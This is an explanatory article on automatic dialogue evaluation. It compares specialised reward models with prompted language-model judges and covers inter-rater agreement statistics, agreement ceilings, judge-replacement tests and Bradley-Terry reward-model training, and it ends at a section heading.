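# Specialised reward models and general-purpose language model judges for evaluating dialogue

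## Two ways to score a conversation automatically

Automatic dialogue evaluation uses a computer model, called an *evaluator*, instead of a human rater to score conversations between people and AI systems. Developers use the scores to choose between versions of a chatbot and, increasingly, to train the next version to give replies that score well.

Either a reward model or a general-purpose judge can score a conversation automatically. A *reward model* learns from preference labels, which record which reply a person (or sometimes another model) rated higher, and it outputs a number that rises with quality. If all its labels come from one sort of conversation, such as tutoring, it is a *specialised reward model*. A *general-purpose judge* is a language model, the kind of text-producing system behind ChatGPT, that receives written instructions and a transcript and writes a verdict without having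 been trained on ratings of the task. The practical question is whether collecting labels is worth the effort when a capable language model can start judging with only a page of instructions.

### Why conversations are hard to score

Free conversation has no answer key to mark replies against. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, point out that many replies to a given message are acceptable, but a dataset typically records only one of them. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the words a reply shares with the recorded one, so a good reply that uses different words gets a low score.

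The quality of a reply also depends on what came before it. "Do you have any pets?" is a pleasant question for a chatbot to ask in its second turn, but a bad one in its fifth if the user has just spent three turns describing her dog. Repetition and contradiction are visible only over several turns, and Smith and colleagues argue that a conversation is more than the sum of its turns. In their data, ratings of late turns tracked people's overall rating more closely than ratings of early turns did, perhaps because people remember the end best.

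Human raters can cope with all this, but they are slow. In the same experiments, crowdworkers chatted with bots for six turns a side, and comparing one pair of bots on one question, such as which sounds more human, took about six hours of labour. At that rate, comparing all 45 pairs among ten bots on a single question would take roughly 260 hours. For *STREAM* (2026), a project on task-oriented dialogue, 53 annotators scored 1,431 sessions on six dimensions, which makes at least 8,586 scores. They read each session in full, along with descriptions of both speakers. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the price of one human preference label at a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, compared with less than a cent for a label from a language model.

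The raters don't always agree, either. The expert panel in *GrowLoop* (2026) was unanimous on only about half of the replies it rated. Its members disagreed about style, what the user was feeling, and whether to offer advice at all. When raters disagree about a reply, an evaluator has no single human rating to imitate.

### What gets a score, and in what form

The smallest unit commonly scored is a single reply, read in context. In *Beyond Task-Oriented and Chitchat Dialogues* (2025), for example, a judge or a human annotator compares two candidate replies on four criteria, including how naturally each reply moves between small talk and task-oriented dialogue. *SDiaReward* (2026) applies the idea to speech. Raters hear two versions of a dialogue and focus on the final turn in light of the earlier ones.

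An evaluator can also score a whole conversation. *ToolTurns* (2026) does this for assistants that use software tools. A language model reads the finished dialogue once for each of five aspects, gives each a mark between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.25, and briefly justifies it. The overall score is a weighted sum of the marks, with correctness counting for 30 per cent. A dialogue that ends in a wholly wrong answer therefore still scores 0.70 if it is perfect in every other respect. That may be too generous, depending on what the score is for.

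The largest unit is the system, such as a chatbot that a company might release. Its score normally combines the scores of replies or conversations, and the method of combining them affects the result. If users prefer one bot's reply on four of six turns, simple averaging credits that bot with 67 per cent of the conversation, while a winner-takes-all rule, which Smith and colleagues also tried, credits it with all of it.

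An evaluator can judge any of these units in two ways. *Pointwise* evaluation scores one item alone, say 4 out of 5, while *pairwise* evaluation picks the better of two. Human raters have long used both. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (2020) lists pairwise choice between single replies and rating scales for multi-turn conversations as the two most common methods at the time. Smith and colleagues found that pointwise ratings depended heavily on the day they collected them, so they ran all four of their bots at once. Pairwise choice avoids the rating scale, but the number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of systems, and a win does not show that the winner is good. An evaluator that gives pointwise scores can always make a pairwise choice by comparing two of them.

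### One tutoring exchange, scored twice

An invented example shows how the two evaluators differ. A pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5 by adding the numerators and then the denominators. In reply A, the tutor tells her that this is not quite right, that she needs a common denominator, and that 3/6 + 2/6 = 5/6. In reply B, the tutor asks her whether 2/5 is more or less than the 1/2 she started with. Both replies are polite and mathematically sound.

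Suppose a specialised reward model has learned from several thousand pairs of tutoring replies in which teachers marked the better one. Given the exchange with Reply A attached, it outputs a single number, −0.4. With Reply B attached, it outputs 1.3. The usual training loss fits the scores so that the gap between two of them corresponds to a probability, and a gap of 1.7 means about an 85 per cent chance that a teacher would choose Reply B. Only the gap is meaningful because, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score would leave every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 1.3 therefore does not show that Reply B is good. The training pairs also compare only replies to the same message, so they do not guarantee that a reply scoring 1.3 here is better than one scoring 0.9 for another pupil.

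The general-purpose judge is given a prompt that contains the task, the exchange, both replies and an instruction to prefer the reply that helps the pupil find her own mistake. The judge might write that Reply A corrects the error but does the work for her, that Reply B gives her a way to see that 2/5 cannot be right, and that Reply B is therefore better. If asked for pointwise scores out of 5, it might give A a 2 and B a 4, with a sentence on each.

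The two evaluators agree here. But suppose the tutoring company now wants a service for pupils who have an exam in ten minutes and need the method quickly. Editing one line of the judge's prompt may well switch its verdict to Reply A. The reward model has no such line to edit, so it has to be retrained on new labels.

The first of two important differences between the methods is where the standard of quality comes from. *JudgeStealer* (2026) draws the same contrast, between criteria that a user supplies at the moment of judging and criteria that the training data fix in advance. Teachers' labels can carry preferences that no teacher wrote down, including some they would struggle to put into words, whereas a prompt contains only what its author thought to include. The language model fills the gaps in the prompt with whatever it absorbed in its own training.

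The two methods also differ in their output: a reward model gives a number, while a language model judge gives a verdict with reasons. A number is convenient for sorting thousands of replies, but a teacher who disagrees with a score of −0.4 has no reasoning to dispute. A written verdict at least makes a claim she can check against the transcript, though the written reasons may not have produced the verdict. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* that a model trained only to name the right winner can pick it by length or style and then write criteria to fit the choice. Their argument is about specially trained judges, but prompting a general-purpose model does not obviously prevent the same problem.

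### Evaluators in between

Several types of evaluator fall between these two. The closest to the specialised reward model is the *general reward model*, which works the same way but learns from broad preference data on assistant answers. Such data are plentiful. Skywork Reward Preference, one of the collections that Chen and colleagues use, has about 80,000 pairs. But people who ask an assistant a question usually want the answer, so a general reward model trained on these preferences could reasonably put Reply A first.

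A *fine-tuned judge* is a language model with extra training in writing verdicts or critiques. Chen and colleagues built one that writes a list of criteria for the case at hand, decides which reply wins on each criterion (or calls a tie), and then names an overall winner. Both the intermediate decisions and the final one are checked during training. Chen and colleagues call trained models of this kind "generative reward models", but Lambert also uses that phrase for prompted judges, so this report uses "fine-tuned judge" to avoid ambiguity.

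Lambert argues that training a separate judge is generally unnecessary, because the leading language models already get extensive training in judging. He makes an exception for tasks that involve substantial private information that is not on the public internet. Whether tutoring or counselling qualifies depends largely on whether a good tutor's or counsellor's sense of the right reply is that kind of information. Plenty of teaching advice is public, but large collections of teachers' choices between particular replies mostly aren't.

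The third intermediate type is the *calibrated judge*, a prompted language model adjusted with a small number of human ratings. These ratings can be included in the prompt. For *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), five people rated each of 36 items and wrote short reasons. When the judge scores a new reply, the system retrieves some of these items and shows the judge all five ratings and reasons for each, including disagreements. Another method uses the ratings to correct the judge's output without changing the judge. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical correction of this kind for cases with too few labels for fine-tuning.

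The simplest correction is a change of scale. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) recommends running each new judge on a small fixed set of conversations that people have already scored, then rescaling its scores to match the mean and spread of theirs. If people average 3.5 on that set with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the judge averages 4.2 with a standard deviation of 0.4, then a 4.6 from the judge is one standard deviation above its average and becomes 3.5 + 0.8 = 4.3. This makes scores from different judges easier to compare, but it cannot correct a judge that ranks the worse of two conversations higher, because rescaling keeps each judge's scores in the same order.

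### From user surveys to prompted judges

The idea of fitting a model to people's ratings is older than language models. In 1997 Walker, Litman and colleagues, in *PARADISE*, proposed a framework for evaluating spoken dialogue systems such as telephone services for train times. Users complete tasks and fill in a satisfaction survey. Linear regression, which finds the weighted sum of some measurements that best predicts another, then estimates how much each feature of the dialogue contributes to satisfaction:

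$$\text{Performance} = \alpha\,\mathcal{N}(\kappa) - \sum_i w_i\,\mathcal{N}(c_i)$$

Here κ is success at the task, corrected for chance; each $c_i$ is a cost, such as the number of utterances spent repairing misunderstandings; and $\mathcal{N}$ puts them all on a common scale. The regression supplies the weights α and $w_i$. In a worked example with made-up data for sixteen users, Walker and colleagues got a weight of 0.40 for success and 0.78 for repairs. Once the weights are known, satisfaction can be estimated without further surveys, which is also the attraction of a specialised reward model today. They cautioned against carrying the weights over to other systems or tasks, and this is still a concern. An early application to real users, *Evaluating Competing Agent Strategies for a Voice Email Agent*, found that the number of turns the user took and the speech recogniser's average score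 together accounted for 42 per cent of the variance in satisfaction.

PARADISE needed researchers to choose the measurements by hand, whereas a modern reward model takes the text itself as input. Such models came out of *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which a system learns by trial and error to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly. The main reference point in Lambert's history is a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, in which people compared clips of a program playing Atari games. Researchers applied the method to language models from 2019, and OpenAI's InstructGPT made it standard in 2022. Elizabeth, Kasicka and colleagues (2025) explicitly link PARADISE's regression to these reward models in *Neural Models and Language Model Prompting for the Multidimensional Evaluation*. For a dialogue evaluation contest, they built both kinds of evaluator: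 small regression models, one for each quality such as empathy or trust, and prompted language models roughly twenty times the size.

Prompted judges became popular in 2023 with MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants. It prompted a language model to act as an impartial judge, give a brief explanation, and finish with a verdict of A, B or a tie. According to Lambert, many developers then also began to use such judges instead of reward models to create preference data, so the labels used to train a reward model may now come from a prompted judge.

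## How far human raters agree, and how an evaluator is measured against them

Researchers usually test an evaluator by collecting human ratings of some conversations and checking how closely the evaluator reproduces them. A result such as "82 per cent agreement with humans" could be excellent or worthless, depending on how often the humans agree with one another and how often careless raters would agree by chance.

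### Agreement on labels

The simplest statistic is *percentage agreement*, the share of items to which two raters give the same label. It works well enough when the labels are about equally common, but is misleadingly high when one label dominates.

Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 conversations good, and they agree on 76 of the 100. If they had handed out their labels at random in the same proportions, both would have said "good" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both "bad" 4 per cent of the time. They would have agreed on about 68 conversations without reading any of them. *Cohen's kappa* measures how far two raters get from this chance level towards perfect agreement:

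$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.76 - 0.68}{1 - 0.68} = 0.25$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. A judge that labels every conversation good would agree with each rater 80 per cent of the time, more often than the raters agree with each other. But chance agreement with such a judge is also 80 per cent, so its kappa is 0.

Kappa suits two raters and unordered categories. For ordered scales, weighted kappa penalises small disagreements less than large ones. Quadratic weights penalise a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point disagreement.

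Many papers describe kappa in words, using bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) lists 0.21 to 0.40 as "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 as "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial". These words can mislead, because kappa depends on how common each label is. If the two raters above had each called 50 conversations good and still agreed on 76, their kappa would be 0.52, and their agreement would be "moderate" instead of "fair".

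*Krippendorff's alpha* also corrects for chance agreement, and it works for any number of raters, even when each rater sees only some of the items, as is common with crowd workers. It equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. The researcher chooses how to measure disagreement, so alpha can handle both categories and ordered scales. For the two raters above, alpha is also about 0.25.

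### Agreement on scores

The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) measures agreement on numerical ratings. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between the conversations rather than from differences between raters or noise. Some versions count a rater who is always one point harsher as disagreeing, and others ignore a constant difference, so a paper needs to state which version it uses.

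*Pearson correlation* measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, and *Spearman correlation* does the same for their ranks. If a judge gives four conversations 2, 3, 4 and 5 where a person gives them 1, 2, 3 and 4, both correlations are a perfect 1, even though the judge scores every conversation one point higher. The one-point difference doesn't matter when choosing the best of several replies, but it does when deciding whether a reply is good enough to send. Pearson is suitable when the size of the gaps between scores matters, while Spearman is safer when only the order matters or when a few extreme scores could dominate the result.

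The choice of agreement statistic can change the impression a paper gives of a judge. *Ask or Answer* (2026), a project on countering health misinformation in conversation, compared one judge's quality scores for 100 replies with the average of three doctoral students' ratings. Exact agreement after rounding was 73 per cent, Scott's pi (which is similar to kappa) was 0.55, Pearson correlation was 0.57 and Spearman correlation was 0.72.

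Small samples can also produce misleading correlations. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (Bonzi, Bourgeade and colleagues, 2026), six people without medical training rated 12 practice medical consultations, with two raters for each. Medical students acted out some of the consultations, and language models wrote the others. The ICC between raters was 0.13 for naturalness, −0.13 for fluency and −0.04 for coherence, so the raters showed essentially no agreement. An ICC estimate can fall below zero when ratings of the same dialogue differ more than chance would predict. Yet the judge's coherence scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with the average human score, and a Spearman correlation of 0.45. If the raters shared no signal, the judge had nothing to match, so the 0.76 is probably due to chance in a sample of only 12 dialogues.

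The same judge did better with a checklist of specific student actions, such as asking about allergies. On 67 recorded consultations, its ICC with the human examiners was 0.41 overall and 0.85 for cases that involved only a patient and no documents. Bonzi and colleagues call these results preliminary, but it makes sense that people and models agree more about whether something happened than about whether a conversation felt natural.

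### The agreement ceiling

Human raters make mistakes, so even a perfect evaluator would sometimes disagree with them. The *agreement ceiling* is the highest agreement any evaluator could reach with a given set of labels.

Suppose that every conversation really is either good or bad, and that each of two raters labels it correctly with probability $p$, independently of the other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong. If they agree 80 per cent of the time, then

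$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.80$$

and the solution above one half is $p \approx 0.89$. A perfect evaluator matches a rater exactly when that rater is right, which is 89 per cent of the time. The ceiling is therefore 89 per cent, not the 80 per cent at which the raters agree with each other. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, made the same point with simulations. A model could beat the agreement between annotators, especially when the annotators were noisy and applied different underlying rules.

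Under the same assumptions, a judge that agrees with each rater 82 per cent of the time is right about 91 per cent of the time, slightly more often than one rater. It is still less accurate than a majority vote of three such raters, which would be right 96 per cent of the time and would agree with a fourth rater 86 per cent of the time.

This calculation also assumes that the errors are independent. If the judge and the raters all overrate long replies, their agreement rises without any gain in accuracy, and it could even exceed 89 per cent. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) treats accuracy against pooled human labels as a lower bound on accuracy against the unseen truth. This holds in the example above, where 82 per cent is below 91, but with shared errors the observed figure can be higher than the true one.

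*MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants in conversations with several speakers, gives a real case close to this example. The judge agreed with human labels on 82.6 per cent of judgments, and humans agreed with each other on 79.3 per cent. By the formula above, the ceiling would be about 88 per cent. The paper describes its judge as statistically indistinguishable from one more annotator, which is about the strongest claim these numbers can support. Claims of human-level judging on other benchmarks, including HEART, which covers emotional-support conversations, need the same check.

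### Averaging several raters

One way to raise the ceiling is to average more raters. Treat each rating as the conversation's true quality plus independent noise, and call the share of variance that comes from true quality the rating's *reliability*, $r$. Averaging $k$ raters leaves the true quality alone and divides the variance of the noise by $k$, which gives

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

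If one rater has a reliability of 0.4, then 0.4 of the variance in that rater's scores is signal and 0.6 is noise. Averaging three raters reduces the noise to 0.2, so the reliability of their mean is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or 0.67.

An evaluator whose scores matched true quality exactly would correlate with the observed ratings only at the square root of the ratings' reliability. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) uses this standard result to set a ceiling for predictions of how safe a street looks. In our example, the perfect evaluator would correlate 0.63 with one rater and 0.82 with the mean of three. A judge with a correlation of 0.6 is therefore close to the maximum when compared with a single rater, but well below it when compared with the mean of three.

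Few projects can afford enough raters to remove the noise, but *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026) analyses 140 samples of second-language speech, each rated by 80 people. A single rater's fluency scores had a reliability of 0.37. The formula predicts a reliability of 0.98 for the mean of 80 raters, in line with the measured values, and a ceiling of 0.99. An individual trained rater correlated only about 0.6 with the consensus. An automatic scorer that correlated 0.75 with the consensus would therefore be better than the average rater but still far from the ceiling.

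A judge's correlation with the mean expert rating is fairly compared with how well each expert correlates with the mean of the others. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a judge correlated more strongly with the mean of 16 experts than pairs of experts did with each other. An ordinary seventeenth expert would probably have done so too, because the mean is less noisy than one expert's ratings. By the same arithmetic, with a reliability of 0.4, two experts correlate at 0.4, but one expert correlates at about 0.60 with the mean of 16 others.

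If researchers estimate the ceiling from the same ratings they use to score the model, the estimate reflects some of the noise in those ratings. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each item's annotators into two groups, one for estimating the ceiling and one for testing the classifier. If the classifier still clearly exceeds the ceiling, the paper treats the result as a sign of a problem such as leaked test labels or a bad estimate, not as superhuman performance.

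### Judges on easy and disputed replies

All of this assumes that there is a true answer and that raters miss it at random. In conversations, raters disagree much more about some replies than others. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) shows how this affects a judge. Its dataset, UPHELD, contains 800 conversations, mostly written by professional script writers, on everyday matters such as choosing a phone, cancelling a subscription or solving a maths word problem. At each point in a conversation, language models proposed the next turn. Five people then compared each proposal with the writer's own turn, without knowing which was which. They rated how similar the two were in content (from 1 to 5) and in style (on three levels), and judged whether the proposal was a reasonable way to continue. There were 30,715 sets of five ratings.

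Average kappa between raters was 0.33, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the items. Subasic and colleagues then grouped the items by how many raters had chosen the most common score, and checked how often a prompted judge chose that score too.

| Raters who chose the most popular score | Human figure | Judge scoring 1 to 5 | Judge answering yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.755 |
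| 3 or 4 of 5 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| All 5 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

The two judge columns are not comparable with each other, because guessing between two answers succeeds more often than guessing among five. Within each column, the judge did better where people agreed, so average accuracy depends heavily on how many disputed items a test contains. A researcher could raise it a good deal just by dropping those items. Noisy labels do not explain all the errors, since the judge that scored from 1 to 5 missed the human score more than a third of the time even when all five people gave the same one.

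The judges' scores also correlated poorly with the human ratings overall. The best of four prompts reached 0.40 for content and 0.35 for style. A much simpler method, which turns each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measures how close the two lists are, reached 0.58 and 0.41. The content and style ratings measure resemblance to a script, so a good reply that takes a different direction scores badly. The low correlations therefore don't show that prompted judges are bad at evaluating dialogue in general. Subasic and colleagues argue that their task-oriented conversations leave less room for different good replies. When they had GPT-4o write two continuations at the same point, it judged the content similar in 93 per cent of cases, against 74 per cent for open-ended questions. This gives their argument some support, though it comes from a single model judging its own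 replies.

The prompts also differed in the question they posed, not only in format. In the yes-or-no prompt without an explanation, the question was whether the two turns contained the same information, while in the version with an explanation it was whether the continuation seemed natural and human. The correlation for content fell from 0.40 with the first prompt to 0.23 with the second, and there is no way to tell how much of that drop came from requesting an explanation.

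The judges' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.13 for reasonableness, the only rating that did not depend on the script. Subasic and colleagues attribute these low correlations partly to lopsided labels, since people found more than 80 per cent of every real model's replies reasonable. On such data, a judge could agree with people most of the time without telling good replies from bad ones, like the judge that always answers "good".

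To do better, Subasic and colleagues built a "mixture of judges", which learns from human ratings how to combine the scores from the prompted judges, the word-overlap metrics and the meaning-based metrics. The best version on UPHELD, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), reached 0.63 for content and 0.61 for style. The paper's main reported result is an improvement of about 30 per cent, but the gain depends on the comparison. For content, the mixture scored only 0.05 higher than the meaning-based metric alone, which reached 0.58.

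The random forest also transferred badly to conversations from two other collections, LLM Arena and Topical-Chat, where its correlations with content ratings fell to 0.23 and 0.32. A support vector machine trained on the same scores did much better, at 0.49 and 0.54, but the best single metrics did just as well, at 0.50 and 0.57. The support vector machine was clearly useful for rating style on Topical-Chat, where it reached 0.55 and no single metric exceeded 0.36. The model that fitted the training conversations best was therefore the least reliable on other conversations, which is a risk for any evaluator that learns from ratings of one kind of conversation.

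### From single verdicts to system rankings

*Item-level* agreement is measured on single replies or conversations, and *system-level* agreement on the ranking of whole chatbots. System-level agreement can be high even when item-level agreement is poor, because random errors cancel out when each chatbot's scores are averaged.

Suppose chatbot A's true average score is 0.2 points higher than chatbot B's on a five-point scale, and a judge's scores for each bot's conversations vary around that bot's true average with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge scores one conversation from each bot, it puts A ahead about 56 per cent of the time. With 400 conversations from each, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.07, and the judge ranks A first more than 99 per cent of the time. Public leaderboards built from many automatic verdicts, such as Arena's AutoEval rankings,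 depend on large samples to reduce random error in this way.

When a judge is biased, more data can make a wrong ranking look more certain. Suppose B writes longer replies and the judge scores every one of them 0.3 points too high, so that B now appears to lead by 0.1. The judge ranks B first about 92 per cent of the time with 400 conversations per bot, and almost always with 4,000. A bias that raised both bots' scores equally would not change the ranking, so the harmful biases are the ones that favour something one system does more than another.

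King and Flanigan (2026), in *Dialogue-SWEBench*, measured how well a judge agreed with human raters on both individual scores and system rankings. They tested 12 systems (four language models, each in three agent designs) that fix software problems by talking to a simulated user. The judge rated each system's dialogues for naturalness and coherence on a three-point scale, and the researchers compared its scores with human ratings of 30 dialogues per system. For the rankings, they took the pairs of systems whose human ratings differed significantly and counted how often the judge put the same system ahead. For naturalness, weighted kappa was 0.70, and the judge ordered all 42 such pairs correctly. For coherence, kappa was 0.51, and the judge ordered 84.3 per cent of 51 pairs correctly.

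Those percentages exclude close calls between systems. Twelve systems make 66 pairs, and the naturalness test skipped 24 of them. A developer choosing between two versions of the same chatbot will often face a close call. The coherence judge also got eight pairs wrong where people saw a clear difference. Some of these errors may be noise, but a consistent preference for one system's habits would also produce them.

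A correct ranking of assistants on one quality may not hold for another. In *ToolTurns*, the judge's agreement with people had a kappa of 0.68 on whether the assistant had completed the task and a weighted kappa of 0.53 on dialogue quality. The judge's quality scores and completion verdicts ranked the assistants quite differently, with a rank correlation of 0.23, so a developer could not have relied on the quality scores to find the assistant that was best at completing tasks, even if those scores agreed well with people's.

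### Can a judge replace a rater?

Kappa and correlation have no built-in pass mark. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a yes-or-no test of whether a judge represents a group of raters about as well as the group's own members do.

1. At least three people label the same sample of items, typically 50 to 100, and the judge labels them too.
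2. The researcher sets one person aside. For each item, she calculates how well the judge's label matches those of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label does.
3. She counts the share of items on which the judge matches at least as well as the absent person, and the share on which the person matches at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
4. She tests whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the person's share minus an allowance, ε. The allowance reflects the fact that human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
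5. She repeats this for each person and corrects for having run several tests. If the judge wins against at least half of the people, it passes.

In an invented case with 100 items, the absent person matches the other raters better than the judge does on 20 items, the judge matches them better on 15, and the two tie on 65. Ties count for both, so the person's share is 0.85 and the judge's is 0.80. If the raters are experts, the judge has to beat 0.85 − 0.2 = 0.65, and it passes (p ≈ 0.007). If they are crowd workers, it has to beat 0.85 − 0.1 = 0.75, and the same labels don't give strong enough evidence for it to pass (p ≈ 0.2). "Can replace an expert" here means that the judge is not much worse than the expert and a lot cheaper.

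Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. With plain prompts, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compared pairs of conversations. GPT-4o matched the majority label 68 per cent of the time and the experts agreed with each other 66 per cent of the time, yet GPT-4o did not win against any of the experts. Each item had only about two raters, so the test had little power to detect a good judge. On a dataset about emotional support for queer teenagers, all six models passed when rating sensitivity, but all six failed on four of the ten aspects, often ones that called for emotional intelligence or an understanding of context.

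Those models are now old. The test also needs the same people to label every item, which crowdsourced projects rarely manage. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items and three human labels for each, replaces one of the three with the judge's label, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The judge passes if any increase in disagreement is reliably no more than a tenth. About 100 items are often enough.

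Across 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each judge used its best prompt. The strongest judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed on 16 of the 20 datasets. The dataset mattered more than the model. Every judge passed on sentiment in restaurant reviews, and none passed on persuasion. Judges also failed on some tasks where people agree. On a dataset about loneliness, alpha among the human raters was 0.90, but replacing one of them with the best judge lowered it to 0.61.

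Both tests compare a judge with the human raters, however good or bad those raters are. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a judge look good by recruiting weak raters. Omar and colleagues found that a judge that labels at random can pass when human alpha is below 0.1, and they recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also point out that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with the raters. For example, if all the raters prefer a tutor who gives away the answer, a judge with the same preference passes easily.

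### Whose ratings count?

The people who hold a conversation, crowd workers who read it afterwards and experts may want different things from it. Finch, Finch and Choi (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Human Evaluator Group on Chat-Oriented Dialogue Evaluation*, tested this with 400 conversations between students and four chatbots. The students rated the conversations they had just held. Crowd workers, other students and chatbot developers then rated the transcripts, using the same instructions and eight criteria.

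Alpha between groups was rarely above 0.5. For overall quality on the five-point scale, it was 0.23 between crowd workers and the students who had held the conversations, and 0.34 between developers and those students. The crowd workers agreed only slightly more with each other (0.29) than with the students, so much of the disagreement between the two groups was probably ordinary disagreement between individuals. There were only three developers, but their alpha with each other was 0.61, which suggests they had a more consistent view of what makes a good chatbot, one that the students did not fully share.

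The groups agreed more when Finch and colleagues compared chatbots instead of single conversations. On five-point ratings, users, crowd workers and outside students saw differences of similar size between the bots. Developers often saw much larger ones, most obviously in grammar. Pairwise choices between conversations varied more from group to group than ratings did, which counts against the common assumption that pairwise choices are more robust.

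When developers collect training labels for a specialised reward model, they choose whose ratings it learns to predict. A model trained on developers' ratings might predict other developers' ratings well and still be a poor guide to what users enjoy. A general-purpose judge is not trained on one group's ratings in this way, but researchers make a similar choice when they select its prompt by checking its scores against those of crowd workers.

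Averaging everyone's ratings can hide lasting disagreement between groups. Omar and colleagues studied DICES-350, a dataset in which people of different ages, education levels, genders and races rated the safety of chatbot conversations. With all the raters pooled, and each judge using its best prompt, four judges passed the replacement test. When the researchers repeated the test within each of 13 demographic groups, only one of the four, Gemma-3-12B, passed in every group. The other three, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, failed with Latinx raters.

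## How a reward model is trained on ratings of one kind of conversation

A specialised reward model starts as an ordinary language model that writes replies. Developers turn it into a scorer by replacing its last layer and training it on conversations that people have rated.

### From rated conversations to a single number

The first step is to collect the ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes this step in detail for assistant answers, and much the same procedure works for tutoring or role play. Annotators saw a prompt and two replies. They rated each reply's helpfulness and four other qualities on a five-point scale, then said whether one reply was slightly better, better or much better than the other, and why. Most pairs had three to five annotators.

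The raw preferences had a weighted kappa of only 0.49. The researchers kept the three most similar labels for each pair, discarded the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three were far apart, and left out the 22 per cent whose average came to no preference. Kappa rose to 0.88 only because this filtering removed disagreements. The remaining 7,118 pairs are clear cases, so a model trained on them learns little about disputed ones.

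Each training example contains the conversation so far, the preferred reply and the rejected reply. Lambert says that in longer conversations, people usually compare replies only at the last turn. If they compare at every turn, the conversation continues with the preferred reply, and each turn gives one example. Pairs can also come from rankings. The InstructGPT team had people rank four to nine replies to a prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap so much that a model overfits if it is trained on them as if they were unrelated, so the team averaged all the pairs from one prompt into a single update. Some projects, such as RoleRM for role play and MathTutorBench for tutoring, combine pairs formed in several ways.

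At each token (a word or piece of a word), a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents the text so far. Its output layer converts the list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers replace the output layer with a much smaller one that computes a weighted sum of the numbers at the final token, and this sum is the score. Training adjusts the new layer and usually the rest of the model as well. Developers mostly go through the data only once, because a second pass makes the model more likely to memorise it.

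Finally, the developers test the model on held-out conversations and count how often it gives the preferred reply the higher score. All the pairs from one conversation must stay together in either the training set or the test set, otherwise the test partly measures memorisation. A stricter test also holds out whole characters, pupils or topics.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

Most reward models convert score gaps into probabilities with a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If replies A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers A is

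$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a 69 per cent chance that a person prefers A. If the person chose A, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37. If the person chose B, it is −ln 0.31 = 1.17. Training then changes the model slightly to reduce the loss. The size of the loss gradient with respect to the gap equals the probability the model gave to the option the person rejected. This is 0.31 if the person chose A, which widens the gap, and 0.69 if the person chose B, which narrows it.

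Suppose 100 people compare these two replies and 70 choose A. If the model gives A a probability of $p$, the labels for A push the score gap up in proportion to $70(1-p)$, and the labels for B push it down in proportion to $30p$. The two balance at $p = 0.7$, where the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) explains that the ratio of two items' strengths in the Bradley-Terry model is the odds that one beats the other. The score gap is the logarithm of those odds.

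The gap therefore depends on how many people preferred each reply, not on how strongly they preferred it. If 70 out of 100 people prefer reply A, the gap is 0.85 whether they think A is slightly better or far better. If 99 out of 100 prefer a reply, the gap is 4.6, even if they prefer it only because the other one has a spelling mistake.

If researchers instead ask three people at a time and train on the majority choice, A wins 78 per cent of the time and the best-fitting gap grows to 1.29. The model then predicts what a panel of three would choose and overstates how likely any one person is to choose A.

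### Ratings, criteria and margins

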